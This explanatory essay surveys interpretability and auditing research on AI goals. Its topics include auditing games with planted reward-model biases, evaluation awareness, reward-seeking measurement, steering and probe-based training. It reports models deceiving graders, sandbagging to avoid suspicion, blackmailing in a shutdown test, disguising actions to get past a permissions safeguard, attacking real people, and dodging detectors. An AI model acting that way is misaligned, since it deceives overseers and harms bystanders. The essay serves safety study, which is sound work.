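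This matters less when an explanation only has to suggest where to look. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the NLA's explanations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the data and found such examples, a result that doesn't depend on the verbalizer being accurate.

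In another case, a rigged tool gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a sum, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method that traces how features influence an output supported this. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Anthropic's researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. Their reading is reasonable, but it depends on when the explanations mention deception, and individual claims in these explanations are often false.

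One black-box model can produce a good hypothesis about another, and people can sometimes confirm it by other means. This is easiest when the explanation concerns something outside the activation, such as a faulty file or the result of a sum. If the explanation is that a model wants its grader's approval, there may be no such outside evidence, so investigators need to check explanations of this kind in cases where they already know what the model wants.

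## Whether a model's goals can be found inside it

To test whether a tool can reveal a model's goals, researchers need a model whose goals they already know. They can make one by training a model to have a particular flaw, and they call the result a *model organism*, after the animals that biologists breed for experiments. In an *auditing game*, investigators who do not know the flaw try to find it. AI investigators have found a planted motive in this way, sometimes by reading the model's activations. How far this result applies to ordinary models depends on what counts as a "goal", a word people use in at least three senses.

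### Three meanings of "goal"

In the loosest sense, a goal is a pattern in behaviour. A programming model that skips every difficult test will score well with a grader that only counts failures. An observer might say that the model wants a high score, though it may have learned only a habit of skipping. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, accept that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward at all.

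A goal can also be a *stored representation of an objective*, which is information in the model about what somebody wants, in a form that a probe or an NLA might read. In the strictest sense, a goal is a *motive that causes the present action*, so the model would have acted differently if that information had been different. Højmark and colleagues use this sense when they define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

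A model can contain information about what its grader rewards without acting on it. Suppose a model learned during training that its grader prefers double quotation marks in code. If a user asks for single ones, the model writes them. This behaviour doesn't reveal the grader's preference, but a probe would still detect it inside the model. If researchers changed the model to represent the grader as preferring single marks, it would still write whichever the user asked for. People also often know what would please their boss and do something else.

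| Model | Behaviour fits the grader's preferences | Activations contain those preferences | Reversing the belief changes the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips hard tests out of habit | Yes | No | No |
| Knows the grader's preferences but follows the user | Only when the user wants the same | Yes | No |
| Seeks reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An investigator who looks only at a model's behaviour can mistake a habit for a goal, and relying only on a probe of its internal activations can lead them to attribute a goal to the model when it is just following its user's instructions.

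The toy game, in which the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but the model was offered a reward for even ones, comes close to this kind of test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even answers became more common as the promised reward grew, so knowing about a reward did not determine how often the model would act on it. The effect of their edit from "rewarded" to "penalized" is evidence of a motive in the strict sense, though only in that fragile setting.

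Even a motive in the strict sense may not reveal a model's ultimate aim. A model might seek its grader's approval as an end in itself, or because approval protects some other aim from retraining. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both cases, since they look the same while a grader is present. But a model with another aim has no reason to keep pleasing graders once they lose their power over it. A motive can also be limited to certain settings. For example, a model may think about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training but never in ordinary conversation.

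### A planted motive

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced an auditing game that used a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 with a deliberately planted flaw. The flaw involved *reward models*, which score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases when answering users and to conceal that it was doing so.

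An auditor sees only the resulting behaviour, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, requesting tips and breaking coding conventions. To win, it has to discover that the model has learned that these behaviours exploit errors in reward models.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that AI auditors could win this game with an SAE whose training data included the documents about the invented paper, but failed with one whose data left them out. The first SAE may therefore have worked like a search engine for incriminating text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the NLA research, points out that a real flaw might come from extremely rare data, or from no particular data at all.

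For the version published in May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE and an NLA on general text that contained nothing about the paper. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the game. It could talk to the target model and, depending on the run, use the SAE, use the NLA or search the target's training data. Claude Opus 4.6 marked the reports. Two of the researchers had first marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the marking rules until Opus agreed with them.

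Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs, according to Anthropic. Auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA across the answer and found explanations describing the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but did not reveal the broader idea of reward-model bias, so auditors could use it to confirm one oddity but not to connect it to the others. The NLA provided that connection, though it did not significantly increase the number of oddities that auditors found.

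If an auditor wins 12% of the time, ten independent runs would include at least one win about 72% of the time. But the grader in this game knew the right answer. Someone auditing a real model would have ten reports, most of them wrong, and would need another way to tell which one to believe.

The best source of evidence was sometimes the training data rather than the model. When auditors could search only the data from the first stage of training, searching alone worked well and the NLA did not help. Auditors who could search the data from both stages did worse, because they assumed that misalignment came from the later stage and mostly looked there, but the NLA improved their win rate.

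Success also depended on reading the right layer. The NLA in the game read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read.

To win this game, a report has to show that the model knows about reward-model biases, but not that this knowledge led it to put chocolate in the recipe. A win therefore establishes only a stored representation. Training taught the behaviours directly, so the model might have learned 47 habits and, separately, the contents of a paper. The NLA, as a copy of the target model, also had the invented paper in its own weights and might have recalled it without reading it from the activation. These possibilities need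 not matter much to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but they matter a great deal to anyone trying to explain why it wrote a particular recipe.

### Planted goals and natural ones

The planted motive is also unusually well defined. It has a name, a paper that explains it and a list of its consequences, all in English, which suits a tool that produces English. A goal that emerges from ordinary training may have none of these. If reinforcement learning slightly favours whatever pleases graders across thousands of different tasks, there may be no written description of the resulting tendency, and it may consist of many partial habits without a single underlying representation.

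Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously. Højmark and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own model organisms, because a small amount of extra training probably creates surface patterns rather than deep preferences.

In one respect, the planted motive is harder to find than a natural one might be, because the model was trained to hide it. Auditors did much better with models without this training. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless ones. However, a saboteur that makes no effort to hide is the easiest kind to catch, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

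Evidence from models that companies train for actual use is messier but bears more directly on natural goals. During a training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (shorthand commands that expand into longer ones). It used one anyway and began its script with a line declaring that it had used none. The NLA's explanations described reasoning about a presumed grader and presented the false line as a way to mislead it. The model's written output contained no such reasoning. The false line is suspicious even without the NLA, because its only apparent use is to persuade a reader. The NLA adds a claim about which reader the model had in mind, but investigators cannot check that claim directly.

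Højmark and colleagues collect further cases. In one, a model accessed the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model wrote this reason down, so finding it did not require examining its activations. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written output mentioned grading.

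Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5 come closest to finding a natural motive in the strict sense. Linear probes showed that the model represents easy-to-cheat tasks differently from hard-to-cheat ones, and that the difference grew during training. Pushing the activations away from the representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. The change in behaviour is more informative than the lower reward, because an imprecise push could lower the reward just by making the model worse at its tasks.

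Models therefore do form representations of graders that nobody planted, and simple tools can detect some of them. But researchers already had the concept of a grader in mind when they built the probe, so the results are much weaker evidence about whether such tools can find goals that nobody has thought to look for.

### Recognising a test

Auditors mostly observe models in made-up situations, and a model that suspects this may act on a different motive than it would in real use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's internal recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions the test.

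In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and its written reasoning did not mention suspecting a test. An NLA explanation from the same transcript read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Opus 4.6 might have refused because it objects to blackmail or because it did not believe the scenario was real, and only the first reason would stop it from blackmailing a real engineer.

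To measure how often Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to it in seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated an explanation of each token's activation, and had a language model judge whether the explanation referred to a test. They marked a transcript as aware if the judge flagged at least one explanation. The judge had to distinguish recognising a test from merely working on an exam-style task, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

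As a control, the researchers applied the method to 50 real programming sessions from inside Anthropic. It flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations, and the researchers took this rate as an approximate noise floor. The measured rate was above 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never expressed any awareness in writing. Written awareness exceeded 5% only in the blackmail test.

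The 5% line is not very reliable, because two cases out of 50 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. Some of the higher results are more convincing. Anthropic reports 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while programming and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% in real conversations whose users had agreed to this use of their data.

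### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

There is no ground truth for what Opus 4.6 believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should alter the model's belief that it was being tested, and checked whether the NLA measure moved in the expected direction.

The researchers first compared evaluations with real use. The measure should be higher in evaluations, and it mostly was. Differences in subject matter could explain part of this gap, because real users seldom send lists of exam questions. The researchers included real requests that Anthropic's systems had flagged as harmful, which are more like the unpleasant situations in alignment tests.

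The researchers next changed the activations. They gave the model a prompt stating that it was in a test and a similar prompt without that statement, recorded the difference in activations, and added a small multiple of that difference while the model worked. Adding it raised the NLA measure in all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the measure, even for evaluations in which the model never wrote about being in a test. This is good evidence that the NLA can detect the pattern, but weaker evidence about what the model believes, because the researchers had put the pattern into the same activations that the NLA then described.

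Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Rewriting the prompts avoids the circularity of altering the activations directly. But it also removes the look of an exam, and an NLA might respond to that look rather than to any belief the model has about being tested.

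The measure moved as predicted each time, so it is useful for comparing one test with another. It is not *calibrated*, which means that a reading of 26% does not tell anyone how often the model believed it was in a test. Part of the reason is the rule that one token out of 50 is enough. If each explanation independently has a chance *q* of mentioning a test, the share of transcripts that the method flags after sampling *n* tokens is

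1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 0.6%, sampling 50 tokens flags 26% of transcripts. For the same model, sampling 10 would flag about 6%, and sampling 200 would flag about 70%.

The method can also miss awareness that the model states outright. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's written reasoning did. Sampling may explain some of the misses, since fifty tokens are a small part of a response that runs to thousands, but the explanations missed the suspicion even for tokens right next to the words expressing it. The absence of test-related explanations is therefore poor evidence that a model believes a situation is real.

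Researchers can also ask the model. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed awareness of one in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed awareness in 11% of interactions. However, a model may lie, or it may recognise a test only when someone asks, without having recognised it while acting.

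Newer models consider far more often whether they are being evaluated. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of episodes, 凤凰网科技 reports. This figure and the NLA results for Opus 4.6 come from different tests and measures, so they do not show how quickly awareness has grown. A model can also consider the possibility without believing it. That distinction makes little practical difference to testers, who could hardly find an episode in that test in which the model had not considered it.

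### How awareness changes behaviour

We can know that a model recognises a test without knowing how this affects its behaviour. Many people expect the model to behave better, and *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports results that fit this expectation. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it.

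A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a programming task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. When the author added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The author calls the result very tentative because it rests on a couple of days' work.

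OpenAI found the opposite pattern. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Statements that they were being evaluated appeared in the models' reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

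The models' success depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. This is presumably because a model that mistakes a warning for a trap will ignore it on purpose. The test cases only approximately matched real ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though it gave the wrong rate for each one.

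Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that awareness of being tested affects their choices. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge gave it a high score if the internal readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts received a high score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for publishing little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair because studies of other models have found effects in both directions. A judge's view that a readout and a choice are connected is also weaker evidence than an experiment that removes the awareness and observes whether the choice changes.

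A model can also use the belief that a situation is unreal as an excuse for causing harm. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A tool that found "this would hurt someone" in the model's activations would have correctly detected what the model could tell, but would have wrongly suggested that it wouldn't attack.

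### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers could test for a goal in the strict sense without reading activations, by changing what a model believes about its grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed a way to do this.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt does not work well, because a capable model may take the prompt for a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example where the grader's preference conflicted with the users', and it wrote what the users wanted. The researchers instead train the model to believe that the grader has a particular preference. They use a language model to write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that describe a world in which the grader prefers, say, single quotation marks. They then train the model under study on these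 documents. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the model can't copy a response from them.

In early trials this gave confusing results. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. In the same way, a model might follow the grader's preference because it infers that users share it. The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other and train two copies of the model. In one copy's documents the grader prefers single quotation marks and the developer prefers double ones, and in the other's the preferences are the other way round. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the rates at which the two copies use single marks, the measure is

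Δ = ln[ *R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁) ] − ln[ *R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂) ]

A positive value means the model sides with its grader. The logarithms keep the measure from shrinking when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%.

The researchers again used model organisms to check the method, training one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most tests, but in three of the four kinds of task it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to training that instilled only a weak preference for users, and to the original model's existing lean towards graders.

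They then applied the method to four snapshots from a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose as reinforcement learning went on. The measure changed comparatively little when neither authority was the grader, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

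A further test, of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool. The model could then finish its programming task only by breaking the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
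| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late snapshot was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any of these documents, so the striking change was that it became mostly honest once it believed its grader rewarded honesty. It did so even though the same documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. This version would have done well on an ordinary honesty test. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same widening gap between the early and late snapshots.

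The method also picked out models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had separately trained a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that altered tests to pass them. On short programming tasks, this version shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For a similar version of Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15, which agrees with Redwood's earlier observation that this model took to reward-seeking less readily.

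These results come from one training run of one model family, on mostly short tasks, and the snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released. Training on the documents also changes the model under study slightly. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a result of zero on an unfamiliar model might mean only that the model did not adopt the new belief. Future models may detect a planted belief and hide their reaction to it.

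Reading a model's activations and changing its beliefs miss different things. Højmark and colleagues had to name the grader, the user and the developer in advance, and they acknowledge that an authority they did not include might influence the model more than any of these. An NLA's output can include a motive that nobody asked about, but it can't show that the motive affects what the model does. Together, the two methods could settle what the auditing game left open. After an NLA has connected the chocolate to reward models, researchers could train one copy of the model on documents in which reward models have come to dislike chocolate while users love it, and another copy on the reverse. If only the first copy stopped adding chocolate, the model had been acting on its knowledge of reward models, whereas if both copies continued, it had been adding chocolate out of habit.

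## Using what is found to change a model

Even if auditors proved that a model adds chocolate to recipes because it expects reward models to score chocolate highly, the model would keep doing so until someone changed it. The case for explainability therefore also needs its third premise, that developers can correct a goal once they have found it and that their method of finding it stays reliable. Developers have used internal findings in four ways. They trace a fault to its source, alter a model's activations while it runs, train the model on what it would say about its own conduct, or reward it according to an internal measurement. Rewarding a model this way may make the measurement less reliable, a risk that tracing a fault does not carry.

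### Tracing a fault to its source

The clearest success concerns Claude Opus 4.6's habit of answering English prompts in Russian. Researchers used the NLA's explanations to find training examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also took five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the explanations named each language. The explanations consistently named the right language well before the model switched to it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. NLAs invent details, but an NLA that was naming languages at random would have named the wrong ones too.

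The explanations also narrowed the search by describing a user whose real first language was Russian, which suggested that somebody had translated the prompts. Searching for Russian alone would not have isolated the fault, because a model's training data contains plenty of legitimate Russian. Once developers know which examples are faulty, they can correct or delete them, and the repair works even if the NLA is wrong about everything else.

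A second fault in Opus 4.6 had a similar origin. On a mathematics problem, the model repeatedly reached the correct answer, 24, but then wrote 48, and its text sounded more and more frustrated. The researchers suspected that it had memorised problems with wrong answers, and they report that NLA explanations again helped them trace the behaviour to the training data.

Anthropic's investigations of misconduct by its models have been less conclusive. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview very rarely broke rules while working as agents. In one case, a safeguard stopped the model from starting a program with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get round it by disguising what it was doing. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during such episodes,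 even when the model's written reasoning did not make clear whether it was aware of what it was doing.

Anthropic also looked for episodes like this systematically. *Section 4b*, from a set of published notes on the system card, describes an automated process that sampled training transcripts and selected those in which SAE features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking or distress were unusually active, at the 99th percentile. The process then grouped these transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour. For the later Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded from internal evidence that the model is aware, while taking reckless actions, that they are transgressive.

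This evidence helps to narrow down the cause. If a model deletes data without representing the action as forbidden, developers can state the rules more clearly. If it represents the action as forbidden and goes ahead anyway, clearer rules will probably not be enough. But the evidence does not explain why the model went ahead despite that representation, and it does not identify anything developers could remove, as they could delete a faulty training example. After disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty. If Anthropic had found and removed a cause, it would have had reason to be less uncertain.

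### Pushing the activations

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights alone. In the version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use, the activation *h* becomes

*h′* = *h* + α‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

where *v* is the direction of the push and α its strength. If α is 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as the activation. When α is too small nothing happens, and when it is too large the model starts to write nonsense.

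In the experiment that changed "rewarded" to "penalized", *v* was the difference between the two rebuilt activations, averaged over five explanations. The researchers added it only at the last token of the prompt's statement of the reward. Adding *v* produced more of the odd numbers that the user had asked for than adding a random vector did. Every answer was still a number, so *v* had changed the model's choice without making its output incoherent.

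A good direction works only if researchers apply it in the right place. In the "grab it" couplet, they also replaced Opus 4.6's activation outright with one rebuilt from the edited explanation, but this had no effect. The same replacement reliably produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the researchers could use an NLA for the layer where earlier work had found the plan.

Directions for emotions have produced larger changes in behaviour, and more side effects. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns that also varied in neutral text. The resulting vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For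 example, when a user reports taking a painkiller, changing only the dose from safe to deadly increases the activity of the "afraid" vector and reduces that of "calm". These results do not show that the model feels anything, and the researchers do not suggest that it does.

They then used the vectors to steer the model in a version of the blackmail test. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of attempts. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate and adding "calm" lowered it, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research. The two vectors had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly. With "desperate" added, the model sometimes cheated while its reasoning read as composed and methodical, so a reader would have seen no sign of what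 was driving the cheating.

Making every model calmer could have a drawback, since adding "calm" also made Sonnet 4.5 more sycophantic. Adding "happy" or "loving" had the same effect, and subtracting any of the three made the model harsher. In one test, a user believed their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory. With "loving" added, it encouraged the user to treat the paintings as a gift. With "calm" subtracted, it swore, told the user they were having a breakdown, and demanded in capital letters that they see a psychiatrist at once.

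Other emotions had effects that would be hard to guess from their names. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail. Anthropic suggests that this removed the model's hesitation.

A lesson from one model can transfer badly to another, as Claude Mythos Preview shows. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same set of notes on its system card, reports that steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering towards frustration or paranoia made it deliberate more and take fewer. A developer who knew only the blackmail results would have expected the opposite. One possible explanation is that the tests provoke different failures. A threat drives the misconduct in the blackmail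 scenario, so calm helps. An agent doing routine work may instead cause damage through carelessness, and unease makes it check its actions.

The same reasoning applies to features with alarming labels. A "security risk" feature may be active because the model is about to do something dangerous, or because it has detected a danger and is about to hold back. In the second case, suppressing the feature would remove the caution and make the model more likely to take the dangerous action. Developers can learn from the label what a feature is about, but they have to run the experiment to learn how it affects the model's behaviour.

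### Removing the suspicion of a test

Researchers can also steer a model to find out what its good behaviour depends on. The released version of Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs of the scenario across six prompts, but in 71% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers removed the Jacobian-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from the model's activations. Stated suspicion fell to 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

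The suspicion had therefore been preventing some of the bad behaviour, though not most of it. In the large majority of the altered runs the model still refused, usually on the ground that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. If the runs are independent, 13 cases out of 180 are consistent with a true rate between about 4% and 12%. That range applies only to the altered model in this scenario, not to how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail a real person. The list of directions also included "experiment" and a fragment of "false", which a model uses for much besides recognising tests, so the change may have disrupted other parts of its reasoning.

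This change is no use as a repair because it made the model behave worse, but testers learned from it that a score of 0% was partly due to the model's disbelief. They could not have learned this from the score alone. Reading the model's reasoning would have revealed the disbelief, but not that it affected the score.

### Training on what a model would say

The same research led to *counterfactual reflection training*, a method that never shows a model the behaviour it is meant to learn. If a model reasons silently with the same representations it uses for reports, then training it to give different reports should also change how it reasons when it isn't asked for a report. The researchers tested this prediction on Claude Haiku 4.5.

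The researchers started with 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's own training environments, let the model begin each one, and cut it off at a random point. Sometimes the model had already done something wrong, and sometimes it had only reached a point where it might. They then added a question, such as what the most honest thing to do would be. To produce an exemplary answer, they gave Haiku 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task in two to four paragraphs.

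The researchers removed the principles from the finished examples and trained the model only on the words of the reflection. In one example, the model had disabled a form's save function to silence a failing test, and the reflection called this deceptive. The training taught the model only what to say if someone interrupted it and asked, and did not replace the bad code with good code.

Nobody interrupted the model during the evaluations. One evaluation used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug, planted one and was now writing a progress report. Opus 4.6 had done much the same in an internal programming session, and "fake" had appeared in the lens before the model wrote any word related to deception. The other evaluation gave the model 100 professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive, such as a legal assistant who must exaggerate risks to inflate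 fees. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most dishonest.

To test whether the new concepts caused the improvement, the researchers removed the directions for ethics-related words that had become more prominent in the lens after training. They removed 176 directions in the test with planted bugs and 63 in the test with hidden instructions.

| Evaluation | Directions for ethics-related words | Original Haiku 4.5 | After reflection training |
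|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | Left in place | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Planted bug | Removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | Left in place | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Hidden instructions | Removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

For planted bugs, removing the directions cancelled nearly all of the trained model's improvement, and the gap between it and the original model shrank from 0.18 to 0.03. The removal did not affect the original model, so it was not simply damaging honesty in general.

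The evidence from hidden instructions is weaker. Removing the directions made both versions more deceptive and only narrowed the gap between them from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the difference must therefore depend on something else, such as ethical concepts missing from the list or changes that the lens cannot detect. Both evaluations concern honesty in one small model, and neither tests whether the training would change a goal that the model was hiding.

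### Training on internal signals

Reflection training works on text and uses the lens afterwards to check what changed. Other researchers want to use internal measurements during training. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls this *intentional design* and compares ordinary training to steering a bus by looking in a fogged-up mirror. Developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again, so they find out what the model learned only after each round of training is over.

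The essay's example is a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire used SAE features to break this change into labelled parts, including pirate speech, arithmetic, encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". A developer could then keep the arithmetic and remove the pirate speech. Eventually, a language model with a written constitution might make this choice for every training example.

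Deleting the pirate part of each change does not work, because the data still rewards pirate speech and the model learns it another way. Goodfire aims to avoid working against the training process, and says other algorithms can make the selection. It says its current techniques can shape relatively simple behaviours. The approach also depends on the labels staying accurate as the model changes, which the essay lists among the hardest unsolved problems.

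Goodfire's main demonstration concerns hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, write long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, marked each claim as supported or not. The researchers then trained one probe on Gemma's activations to find the claims in a text and another to estimate which were false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the system prompted Gemma in a separate conversation to decide whether to keep, withdraw or correct it.

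Two further probes scored withdrawals and corrections, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring ones more likely. Computing rewards with these probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of every 100 hallucinations, training prevented 10, and the model withdrew or corrected another 13. Another 35 were avoided because the corrections stayed in the text and made the model more careful about what it wrote next. The original model, without the additional training, produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations when it had the same monitor and corrections were placed in its text. Much of the benefit therefore came from monitoring the model rather than changing its weights.

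The trained model still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so it did not achieve this by saying less, and its scores on standard tests hardly moved. But the monitor caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and repeated or severe corrections occasionally caused the text to break down. Gemini also marked both the training data and the final results, so any consistent mistake in its marking would affect both, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

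### When a measure becomes a target

Many safety researchers think that developers should never train a model on internal signals. A model trained to satisfy a detector for bad motives may lose the motives, or it may keep them in a form that the detector misses, and developers would see the same reassuring reading in both cases. Schools that judge teachers by exam results face a similar problem, because results can improve without better teaching.

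Discarding the models that a detector flags can make an unwanted aim less common while leaving only the cases the detector misses. Suppose that developers train 100 versions of a model and 20 of them have an unwanted aim. A detector finds 15 of the 20 without raising any false alarms, and the developers discard those 15. Only 5 of the remaining 85 have the aim, so its share has fallen from 20% to about 6%. But the detector now gives all 85 a clean reading, so it can't help identify the 5 bad ones. Training a model against the detector applies this kind of pressure repeatedly, through many small adjustments.

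In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's and Zvi Mowshowitz's well-known statements of the objection and agrees with them about straightforward uses in language models. Anthropic makes a related point about emotions. Training a model not to express distress may leave the underlying representation in place and teach the model to mask it, so Anthropic would rather have the distress show.

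Prasad and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy read what the model being trained had written, and the probes read the copy's activations. The model being trained could therefore affect its reward only through its text, not by changing its internal representations. After training, the researchers ran the same probes on the trained model, and the probes selected good corrections about as well as before. The researchers conclude that, in this case, learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe. They add that this could change with more training.

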